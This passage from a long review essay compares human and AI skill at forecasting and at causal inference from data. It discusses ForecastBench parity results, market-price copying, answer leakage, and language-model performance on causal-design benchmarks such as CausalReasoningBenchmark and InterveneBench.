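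The problems also cover only part of what interpreting evidence involves. Each one either states the relevant probabilities or lets the participant ask for them. A researcher who wants to know whether breast screening saves lives has a harder task. Women who attend may have a lower death rate because doctors catch their tumours early, or because healthier women are more likely to attend. Bayes' rule helps only once the researcher has worked out how probable the records are under each explanation, and both explanations may predict the same records. No problem in either survey contained a confounder or asked whether the data could identify an effect. The useless scan comes nearest to a test of abstention, but the participant still had every number needed to see that it was useless. Atanasov (2023), in a review of ways to spot forecasting talent, cites Mellers and colleagues for the claim that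 accurate forecasters tend to excel at other quantitative and logical tasks, and their results go no further than that.

### Allowing for general ability

Larger studies have since looked at which mental abilities predict forecasting accuracy. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, gave a battery of cognitive tests to 170 people recruited on Facebook, and later to another 1,194. Both groups also forecast the values of economic, political and entertainment statistics. Overall test performance correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.71 in the first group and about 0.67 in the second, so it accounted for roughly half the variation.

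This correlation is much stronger than the 0.23 that Mellers and colleagues report between a single intelligence test and Brier scores in the earlier tournaments. A long battery measures ability more reliably than one test, and people who volunteer for a geopolitical tournament probably differ less in ability than people who answer an advertisement on Facebook. The forecasts also differed. Predicting where a statistic will be in a few weeks mostly means extending a pattern, which several of the tests also required.

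The battery mixed ordinary intelligence tests, such as vocabulary and visual puzzles, with tests of reasoning about probability. One of the most informative tests measured denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 chances in 100 as better than 1 in 10 because nine is more than one. It takes two or three minutes, and its score alone had a correlation above 0.5 with forecasting accuracy. But since people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the other, the total score can't show whether probabilistic reasoning matters apart from general intelligence.

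*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports a one-hour test developed from the same project. Sensitivity to base rates (how often events of a given kind happen) and Bayesian reasoning both predicted forecasting accuracy, even after the researchers controlled for more traditional measures of intelligence, which Mellers and colleagues did not do. This result is the best evidence that the two skills are not completely separate in people, though only for interpretation that consists of combining known probabilities.

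The full test accounts for 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, but it includes real forecasting questions, so part of that figure is past forecasting predicting later forecasting. In an earlier version, the reasoning tasks alone accounted for about 40% and the whole test for more than 60%, according to the newsletter *Telling the Future*, whose writer took part in the original tournaments. That version was also better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. Failing to understand probability may be enough to make someone a poor forecaster, but excellent forecasting takes more than understanding it. In the latest version, a third of known superforecasters scored below the top quarter.

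Coherence has also predicted forecasting accuracy. For *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) wrote a questionnaire on the rules of probability, such as how the chance that two things both happen relates to the chance of each. In three forecasting tournaments, scores on it predicted accuracy better than every other personal or demographic measure they collected. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, had earlier found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy.

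Coherent beliefs can still be wrong about causes. A farmer breaks no rule of probability by giving a 90% chance that irrigation protects the soil and a 10% chance that it doesn't.

Merkle and colleagues' results give a small hint that the two skills separate. Of the tests in their battery, graph reading is perhaps the closest to interpreting data, yet it was among the least useful for measuring the general ability behind the other scores. Their procedure for choosing which test to give next usually left it until last. Graph reading may be a partly separate skill, or the test may have been too easy or too noisy.

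### What top forecasters write

A forecaster's written reasons might show more directly whether good forecasts come from good interpretation. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues analysed the explanations people submitted with their forecasts in a decade of IARPA tournaments. One question asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between June and September 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un seeks attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. The second forecaster was using a comparison class, a set of similar cases from which to estimate a base rate.

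There were too many explanations to read by hand, so the researchers trained a program to recognise comparison classes from words such as "average", "last" and "year". They used existing software to measure dialectical complexity, or how seriously a writer takes opposing considerations. Top forecasters used more comparison classes, wrote more about the past and scored higher on dialectical complexity. Training and teamwork, which earlier experiments had shown to improve accuracy, changed people's explanations in the same ways. But the training might have improved accuracy by some other route and changed the writing as a side effect, so these results don't show that writing this way makes forecasts more accurate.

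These measures capture how people argue, but nobody checked whether the arguments were true. A forecaster could cite the right comparison class, consider both sides and still give the wrong cause for North Korea's behaviour. Taking rival explanations seriously helps with any interpretation of evidence. Comparison classes can help too, but as with the regulator's safety reviews, the raw rate for a group can be the right forecast and still mislead anyone who wants to know what causes what. Asking how often something happens in similar cases is the habit that most improves forecasts, but a causal analyst also has to ask how those cases came to be in the group.

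### Reasoning about what might have happened

Tetlock has argued that forecasting and understanding the past can't be separated. He says people who forecast well are good at counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, a liberal who dislikes Ronald Reagan might still accept that the Soviet Union could have survived without him, and a conservative who admires Reagan might accept that it would have collapsed anyway. Tetlock also describes superforecasters as unusually willing to admit that they could easily have married someone else. When ordinary people think about the accidents that led them to their partner, they often become more convinced that fate brought them together.

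The argument is plausible but incomplete. Someone who thinks the Soviet collapse was inevitable will probably be too confident about the next crisis. But accepting that history could have gone several ways is a way to avoid overconfidence. Explaining what caused the collapse requires estimating how much difference Reagan made, and a person can be open-minded about that question without being good at answering it.

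Later in the same seminar, an audience member asked whether superforecasters are also good at coming up with questions. Tetlock replied that nobody knew how closely skills at forecasting, explaining and questioning are correlated, and doubted that many people excel at all three. Tetlock had said earlier that scientists admire thinkers who explain many facts with one elegant theory, whom he calls hedgehogs, after an essay by Isaiah Berlin. He said good forecasters of messy events are more often foxes, who borrow useful pieces from rival theories and feel no loyalty to any. If the two styles suit different tasks, some separation between forecasting and explaining could come from temperament as well as ability.

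Tetlock's earlier book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), reports that specialists tended to accept claims about how history might have gone when those claims suited their politics. When told to imagine that researchers had made a discovery in the Kremlin archives, they criticised the research methods more harshly if the discovery went against their views. Foxes did this less than hedgehogs and were also better forecasters, which suggests that a willingness to be wrong helps with both forecasting and interpreting evidence.

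Ordinary causal judgements may draw on the same mental processes as prediction. *Causal Judgment in the Wild* reports a study that asked people how far Joe Biden's victories in particular states had caused him to win the 2020 US election. A model that used only election forecasts and the list of states he had won could predict their answers. People seem to judge a cause by imagining alternative outcomes, much as a forecaster does. But this is evidence about how people pick causes, and someone can use the same processes for both tasks and still get one of them wrong.

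Counterfactual judgements are hard to score because nobody can rerun history with one event changed. Intelligence agencies face this problem after a failure, when they decide what they should have done differently and advise analysts accordingly, without learning whether the other method would have worked. In 2017 IARPA started a programme on the problem, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, and noted that researchers had done little to measure how accurate such judgements are. Hundreds of people then predicted outcomes in complex simulations, including the strategy game Civilization V. In a simulation, the organizers can change an earlier event and see what follows.

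FOCUS could have supplied the missing comparison, since the same people could make ordinary and counterfactual forecasts about one simulated world and be scored on each. IARPA says the programme helped analysts learn from the past, but its public account includes no accuracy figures. No published result appears to show whether the best ordinary forecasters were also the best at counterfactuals.

A newer benchmark, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), could fill the gap. It uses Freeciv, a free game in the style of Civilization. Lee and colleagues save a game at turn 60, change one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and let the game continue, so forecasts about the effect of the change can be scored like any other. So far they have tried the benchmark on only ten people, who answered 24 ordinary forecasting questions and none about the effects of such changes.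 The group's average forecast was about as good as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Lee and colleagues treat this trial as a check that people can do the task at all.

Another American programme, Ground Truth, set both kinds of task. It tested social scientists' methods on simulated societies whose causes the designers knew exactly, as Naugle describes in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* In each round, research teams had to explain the causes of events, predict what would happen and recommend an action. At first the organizers limited the data, as real life does, and the teams were less accurate than hoped. Later rounds offered far more data. The scores compare teams using different methods, so they can't show whether the two skills go together in individuals.

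Historians may be able to do without simulations. *Predicting the Past* (2025), by Gill, Trachtenberg, Tetlock and colleagues, brings testable predictions to the study of history, and a research project of the same name is piloting the approach. Scholars state their assumptions and what they infer about a gap in the historical record, so that others can test whether the inference is accurate. For example, a newly opened archive might show whether a minister had read a warning before a war, but it would be much less likely to show whether the war would have started anyway.

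### Many experts, one dataset

Experts often draw very different conclusions from the same data, which leaves room for differences in skill at interpretation that can be compared with skill at forecasting. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93). The teams adjusted for different sets of possible confounders. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation in their results.

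In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty* (Breznau et al., 2022), 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams found that it does, some found the opposite, and many found no clear effect. About a quarter of the teams' conclusions supported the hypothesis and about 60% rejected it. In the remaining cases, the teams concluded that the data couldn't test it. The organizers recorded the decisions each team made, but more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained.

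Nobody knows the true answer to either question, so nobody can say which teams did well or whether the disagreement reflects a wide range of skill. Some of it may have little to do with skill, because a loosely worded question lets competent analysts measure different things. Neither Silberzahn and colleagues nor Breznau and colleagues had forecasting records for their analysts, so they couldn't check whether the better forecasters reached more similar conclusions or were readier to say that the data couldn't settle the matter.

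No published study appears to have given the same people both ordinary forecasting questions and causal problems based on observational data. The materials for such a study already exist. Tournament organizers have records of thousands of forecasters, and simulation designers can produce datasets with a known causal effect or with an effect that no analyst could identify. Participants would also have to take an intelligence test so that researchers could control for general ability.

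## How well AI systems forecast, and what their scores measure

Researchers lack a comparison of people's skill at forecasting and at interpreting evidence, but they can make one much more easily for AI systems, because they can give one model thousands of problems of both kinds. First they need to know what each test measures. By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as the best people on the questions researchers usually set. Part of that accuracy comes from interpreting evidence, but much of it comes from finding information quickly, extending familiar patterns and, on some tests, copying the forecasts of human crowds.

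### How ForecastBench works

The main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Every two weeks, the institute releases questions about future events, and it scores the answers as the outcomes become known. Each current round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from regularly updated records. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain month than its average over the past year. The market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. The two types of question count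 equally towards the overall score.

The human baseline dates from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 questions. Each first worked alone on 20 randomly chosen questions. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096. The median forecast from 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

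AI systems released since then have answered different questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it compares a forecaster's squared error with that of the market price. On dataset questions, it fits a statistical model that attributes each penalty partly to the forecaster and partly to the question. If superforecasters beat model A by 0.03 in 2024, and model B beat model A by 0.02 on later questions, the superforecasters' estimated lead over B is 0.01, although they and B never answered the same question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, acknowledge that their comparison of superforecasters with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 depended entirely on such links through other models.

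### From a clear gap to likely parity

In October 2025, superforecasters led the adjusted table with a score of 0.081 (lower is better), and GPT-4.5 was the best AI system with 0.101. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that by January 2026 a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from the company Cassi had cut the lead to 0.017. In March the institute adopted the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always answering 50% earns 50, and perfect foresight earns 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds report in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best AI systems 67.9. They projected that AI would match superforecasters in May 2027 if the trend continued in a straight line, with a range from April 2026 to May 2028.

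In July 2026, near the start of that range, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, the best of them, and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. With p-values this high, the data are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

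The institute cautioned that the superforecasters' forecasts were two years old, that the statistical link to them was weakening with time, and that the rankings could change as more questions resolved. It said the results fitted parity between AI systems and superforecasters better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

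Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the announcement. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the institute compared improving machines with a single snapshot of people who had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The snapshot is a real weakness. But the superforecasters did have a group stage, with brief and limited teamwork, so Good Judgment goes too far in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* when it says they did not work in teams. Questions received eight forecasts on average, whereas the company normally assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question and lets them update as news arrives. Good Judgment also argues that many of the questions, including some market questions, reward looking up records, while its clients ask about new situations with little data.

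The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems, or bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The latest results, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), put the gap at only 0.26, which is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places, down from the top nine in spring.

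The Metaculus results therefore support the finding of rough parity without relying on forecasts from 2024. They don't show how the bots reached their answers, and the bots could still look up prices for similar events on other platforms.

### What a copied price scores

Entrants to ForecastBench's main leaderboard see the market price from about ten days before their forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

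Copying market prices works well because of how the Brier score is calculated. If prices are perfectly calibrated and nobody knows more than the prices reflect, someone who copies a price p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), the part that comes from the event's own uncertainty. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so half the events in this invented example are very unlikely.

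| Share of questions | Price | Expected penalty for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2% | 0.02 |
| A quarter | 10% | 0.09 |
| A quarter | 30% | 0.21 |
| All questions | | 0.085 |

The copier scores 0.085 without reading anything about the events. An analyst who ignored the prices and studied every question might end up 10 percentage points away from the right probability each time. These errors would add 0.1², or 0.01, to the average penalty. The analyst would then score 0.095, worse than the copier, despite having interpreted a great deal of evidence fairly well.

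A forecaster can beat the copier only by noticing something the market price doesn't reflect. If the events priced at 30% are an even mix of events with a 10% chance and events with a 50% chance, a careful reader who can tell them apart lowers the average penalty on that group from 0.21 to 0.17. This improves the overall score by 0.01. This insight into a quarter of the questions therefore changes the score far less than access to the price does.

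In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (August 2026) measured how much ForecastBench's entrants added to the market price. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and after a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close, beating the price by 0.022 and 0.017.

Dominus describes the test as a comparison with the price that entrants had been shown, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due. That price was more accurate because it was ten days newer (0.077 against 0.084, where lower is better). Some entrants may have improved on the price they saw without matching the newer one. About a quarter of the systems on the leaderboard did score better than they would have by copying the older price, though Dominus didn't test whether luck could explain their margins.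 A system could also gain accuracy by looking up the newer price, without any judgement of its own.

Dominus argues that the results for Cassi and the superforecasters need no correction for multiple tests because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its benchmark before seeing any scores. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it was leading on many of the same questions. Cassi also openly uses market prices. When its forecast differs a lot from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it, which improved its overall score by nearly 0.01 in the January results. But a system that only copied the due-date price would have scored the same as that price, so if Cassi's margin over it isn't luck, the system is adding something, which may be insight into the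 events or skill at finding a better price elsewhere.

According to Dominus, in the institute's own simple tests of language models without search tools, the models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index for market questions when they weren't given the market price and 68.1 when they were. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. When the models departed from the price, their forecasts usually got worse.

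Forecasts that resemble the market price weren't necessarily copied from it, since an excellent independent forecaster would often agree with an accurate market. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right, but their margin suggests that they added their own judgement. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a self-published preprint by Vaticinus Research (2026), also found that superforecasters added far more to the price than language models did, although it had only one round of human forecasts.

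### How answers leak into tests

Live tests take months, so many developers test their systems on past questions instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak into such tests. Search engines often misdate pages, and website owners update old articles, so a search limited to earlier dates can return later news. The ranking of results can also reveal the outcome. A search for a small town, limited to the month before an earthquake there, might put articles about fault lines first because so many people read them after the earthquake.

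The choice of questions can leak answers even when the search results don't reveal them. Suppose a developer in 2026 collects resolved questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?" They must all have resolved yes, because a no can't be confirmed until 2030. A model that learns this pattern can answer every question correctly without any information about the events.

Training is another source of leakage, as the drop in WorldReasoner scores on newer questions suggested. Karger and colleagues warn that developers' stated cut-off dates may be inaccurate and that later stages of training can add newer facts.

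Even a little leaked information can affect a close result, as an earlier claim of parity shows. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that scored 0.108 on ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. The questions had already resolved, and the system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If leaks were spread at random and the system read ten results per question, about 15% of questions would have had at least one leak. Knowing the answers to 3% of typical questions would be enough to produce the 0.003 gap. The leaks may have revealed much less than the answers, but a test on resolved questions can't establish parity when the margin is this small.

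### Growth that suddenly stops

Leakage and copying make scores too high. Yes/no scoring can also hide large errors, as Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* They had about 30 language models forecast quantities, such as the number of people who would catch a disease. Each model gave five values, ranging from one that the outcome should fall below 10% of the time to one that it should fall below 90% of the time. The researchers scored the whole range with a measure equivalent to summing Brier scores over every possible threshold.

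In one experiment, researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until public-health measures brought them down. The models saw only the growth phase, as a list of unlabelled numbers. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between general capability and accuracy. When the researchers replaced exponential growth with steady growth and kept the sudden drop, the correlation became +0.61.

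The more capable models had recognised the exponential pattern and raised the top of their range to follow it. Suppose a disease is causing 1,000 cases a week when two models make their forecasts, and the number later falls to 300. The weaker model gives 20,000 as its high value and the stronger one gives 500,000. On the question "Will there be more than 1,000 cases?", neither can lose more than one point. But the score for the high value deducts a tenth of the amount by which it exceeds the outcome, so the weaker model loses 1,970 points and the stronger one loses 49,970.

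Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in records of COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation. They had picked those episodes because the trend broke, which puts any forecaster who follows trends at a disadvantage. The measles data are more persuasive because they cover every usable season in American states from 1928 to 1962, whether or not an outbreak ended abruptly. In those data, more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). On the simulated games of ForecastBench-Sim, more capable models had better yes/no scores on long-range questions but worse scores for the whole range.

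Unlabelled numbers give a model little to interpret, so some of these failures may only show that extending a curve is risky. Telling the models what the data were helped in several cases. For COVID-19, the more capable models became the better forecasters. For hyperinflation it made no difference, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. When forecasting prices in Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, but it gave that possibility almost no weight. It followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

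### Finding evidence and weighing it

A forecaster has to find evidence and then judge what it implies. The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to separate these two tasks in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 1,417 questions from October 2025 and saved about 10,000 web pages for each, so that AI agents could do research without seeing later news. They then gave the same models ready-made research summaries and no search tools.

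| Brier score | Own research | Supplied summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was the best forecaster when it did its own research but fell behind Gemini when both had the same summaries. Its lead therefore seems to have come from finding better information. With the summaries, Grok was much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones but much worse calibrated, so its overall score barely changed.

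Finding evidence and weighing it aren't fully separate, because an agent has to interpret what it has read to decide what to look for next. Comparisons on identical evidence are therefore the best guide to how well a model weighs it. With the same summaries and instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.129 and its predecessor 0.138 (lower is better), so the newer model got more out of the same text. But adding forecasting tips to the instructions had improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by even more, from 0.141 to 0.129. Some of what looks like better judgement may be habits, such as staying close to base rates, that improve forecasts on almost any subject.

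Accuracy can also improve without any new interpretation. Averaging the four agents' forecasts gave a score of 0.125, better than any single agent's, because their errors partly cancelled out. FutureSearch's own system reached 0.119, partly through averaging and corrections based on past calibration.

The clearest evidence about interpretation comes from forecasting mistakes. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus's worst forecasts and found serious reasoning errors in 24. They judged most of the others to be good forecasts with surprising outcomes. One question asked whether Nigerian university lecturers would hold a national strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. Their union had begun a short warning strike, and its president said the next stage "will be total and there will be no going back". Opus gave a 72% chance of such a strike, and none took place. FutureSearch's system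 gave a 30% chance, citing progress in the negotiations and the union's habit of giving the government more time.

The union's threat to strike had a likelihood ratio near 1, because a union bargaining for a better offer would be about as likely to make it as a union about to strike. Opus treated it as strong evidence for a strike. The experts often found similar errors, where the agent misjudged leaders' incentives or whether they would do what they said.

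Such errors may affect a forecasting score less than one might expect. De Neufville (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks that AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but that judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. In his account, people often rely on judgement because they lack time to research every base rate, whereas an AI agent can do a week of that research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville has a commercial interest in AI forecasting, but his account fits Opus's results.

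### What interpretation contributes to the score

A Brier score alone is a weak measure of how well a forecaster interprets evidence, because it also depends on how predictable the events were and what information the forecaster had. A forecaster's improvement on a market price it saw is more informative, as is the difference in score between forecasters who read identical evidence. Both margins tend to be small. Superforecasters beat the market by 0.017, and the newer Gemini beat the older one by 0.009, whereas copying the market beats always answering 50% by about 0.17. Someone choosing an AI system for its judgement should therefore pay more attention to these two margins than to its place in the overall table.

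Even these margins measure only how well a system judges what will happen, and a system could achieve them without understanding how events affect one another. In the original ForecastBench tests, Karger and colleagues also asked for the probability of pairs of events, such as a recession and a record stock market. The best model scored 0.130. Multiplying the superforecasters' separate forecasts, as if the events were unrelated, would have scored better, at 0.076.

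Those models are now old, but newer ones still had difficulty with questions that depend on a condition. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions around late 2025 and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. In November 2026, experts at the institute still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on these questions, though they had no current measurements.

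Skill at conditional questions would still not be enough to identify causes, because the condition may be a clue to something else, as irrigation was to soil type. Alexander points out that the Democrats might win the 2026 elections because the economy is weak, and the economy might then stay weak in 2027 whatever they did.

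## How well AI systems draw causal conclusions from data

Researchers have to give a model causal problems to learn whether it can separate the effect of an election from the effect of the economy that influenced it. The better models usually name a suitable method when they are given the data. They are less reliable on the details that make the method valid, and on choosing experiments when they must collect the evidence themselves.

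The early tests were more like logic puzzles than research. In CLadder (2023), which has about 10,000 questions, a model reads which variables influence which, along with some probabilities, and answers questions about causes. In Corr2Cause, which has more than 400,000 questions, a model reads only which variables are correlated and judges whether a causal claim follows. For example, if A and B are unrelated but each is correlated with C, then C can't be causing both. Models of the time did little better than guessing on Corr2Cause. CLadder results are harder to interpret because the questions also require arithmetic, so a wrong answer may be a calculation error (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*).

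Recent models do well on some causal questions. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, gave 17 models yes/no questions about simulated systems, such as whether one variable affects another, and let them request data. Nine models got at least 96% right in their best set-up. But the questions specified which relationship to examine, and researchers often have to work that out themselves.

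### A benchmark problem step by step

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) takes its problems from published research and textbooks. One comes from a study of whether voting is a habit. Before a local election in November 2007, a large mail programme sent letters to randomly chosen households. The question is how much voting in that election changed people's chance of voting in a primary the following January. The model is given the voting records and told who received which letter.

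These invented figures show how the problem works.

| | Letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Voted in November | 400 | 300 |
| Voted in January | 210 | 200 |

Suppose that 330 of the 700 people who voted in November (47%) voted again in January, while 80 of the 1,300 who stayed at home in November (6%) voted in January. People who follow politics tend to vote in both elections anyway, so the 41-percentage-point gap can't be taken as the effect of voting once on the chance of voting again. Interest in politics is a confounder, and the records don't measure it.

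The letters offer a way round this. Because chance decided who got one, the two columns contain equally interested people on average. The letters raised November turnout from 30% to 40%, and January turnout from 20% to 21%. If they affected January only by getting people to vote in November, then 100 extra voters in November produced 10 extra voters in January:

effect of voting = (21% − 20%) / (40% − 30%) = 10 percentage points.

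The letters are an instrument, like the irrigation subsidy. An analyst could still mistake the 1-point difference, which is the effect of a letter, for the effect of voting. The 10 points apply only to people whom a letter persuaded to vote, and people who always or never vote might respond differently. The calculation also assumes that the letters put nobody off voting and that nobody was still acting on them in January, neither of which the records can prove.

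A campaign that only wants to predict who will turn out in January should use the 47% and the 6%.

### Naming a method and specifying it fully

CausalReasoningBenchmark has 174 questions based on 139 real datasets from 73 research papers, mostly in political science, and three textbooks. For each question, the model describes its research design and then estimates the effect and its uncertainty. Sawarni and colleagues score the design (the identification step) separately from the estimate.

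Besides instruments, the questions involve three main designs. Difference-in-differences compares the change in an outcome over time between places that adopted a policy and places that didn't. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who barely won and those who barely lost. The third design adjusts for measured confounders, as the regulator did by separating high-risk from low-risk systems. Sawarni and colleagues tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3.

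| Design | Questions | Right strategy | Fully right design | Median error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 9.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21.0% |
| Measured confounders | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4.0% |
| Instrument | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50.1% |
| All, including one randomized trial | 174 | 81% | 38% | 13.5% |

The overall figure of 38% fully correct designs understates how well GPT-5.3 did. In 28 of the regression discontinuity questions, it called the effect a "local average treatment effect" where the answer key had "conditional average treatment effect". Economists often use the first term for this design, so the difference is mostly one of labels. Accepting that term would raise the figure to as much as 54%.

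Another 24 failures came from one dataset about home visits to infants. GPT-5.3 treated the data as a randomized experiment and adjusted for nothing, although the description listed 25 characteristics of the families and never mentioned randomization. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the question caused the error. The programme behind the data was a randomized trial, but a statistician later removed some of the treated families to create a practice problem in which the groups differ. Memorized information about the original trial may also have contributed to the error.

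On questions about measured confounders, GPT-5.3 chose the right strategy only 40% of the time, yet its estimates were typically within 4% of the reference. Adjusting for the confounders presumably made little difference to many of these answers. As with the drag law, a nearly correct estimate is weak evidence that the reasoning was correct.

A more serious weakness appeared on the instrument questions, where the typical estimate was off by half. One of these questions was whether having sisters changes men's views on gender roles. The original researchers used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument because it is nearly random. GPT-5.3 identified the right cause and outcome but missed the instrument and adjusted for measured characteristics instead. This resembles the mistake of comparing people who voted in November with people who didn't.

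The most common fault overall, found in 42 of the 108 failures, was leaving out a necessary control variable. In ten failures, GPT-5.3 controlled for a variable it should have left out, such as a consequence of the treatment. If irrigation causes erosion by disturbing the topsoil, an analyst who compares only fields with equally disturbed topsoil will hide the effect they want to measure.

Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, in *CauSciBench*, found similar weaknesses in older models. They drew more than 300 questions from published studies, textbook examples and simulated data, and asked the models for the whole analysis, from choosing a method to interpreting the result. They scored method choice from 0 to 100, penalizing both wrong choices and missed ones. On the questions from published studies, OpenAI's o3 scored 65 and the small GPT-4o-mini scored 18. They also report variable choices for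 four OpenAI models, which picked the right outcome at least 92% of the time but the right controls only about half the time.

Models often defaulted to ordinary regression, which by itself measures correlation. For one question, about the effect of education on earnings, that would mean comparing men with more and less schooling, who may also differ in ability and family background. The answer key instead uses the presence of a four-year college in a man's county as an instrument, which gives an estimated wage increase of about 14% per year of education. That estimate may also be biased, because counties with colleges may differ in other ways that affect pay. In a benchmark built from real studies, the answer key is usually an expert's best estimate, so a model that gives a different answer isn't necessarily wrong.

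This problem is worse when the model sees no data. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave models a description of a policy and its setting and asked them to design a study of the policy's effects. The benchmark draws on 744 published social science studies, but the main test uses 74 from 2025, which models are less likely to have memorised. An automated grader compared each design with the published one and scored it from 0 to 1. GPT-5.1 scored highest of the 12 models, at 0.578. It chose the same method as the original researchers 49% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 matched their method most often, 54% of the time.

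Of the 74 studies, 42 used difference-in-differences. A program that always proposed it would have matched the published method 57% of the time, more often than any of the models. This is a poor result for the models, but it also raises doubts about the scoring, because several designs may be reasonable for one policy and the grader gives full credit only for the one the researchers used.

Shi and colleagues also divided the work among several agents that proposed a theory, chose a method, wrote code and criticised the result. With this setup, GPT-5.1's overall score rose to 0.665. Its scores for choosing controls and outcomes improved greatly, but its score for choosing a method rose only from 49% to 52%. Checking its own work seems to have helped the model more with completing a design than with choosing one.

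### Recognising familiar traps

A model may have learned the standard methods and still miss a trap in the data. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalPitfalls, a benchmark that tests for this with 75 questions about simulated data, covering 15 kinds of trap. One is Simpson's paradox, the reversal that made safety reviews look harmful in the regulator's table.

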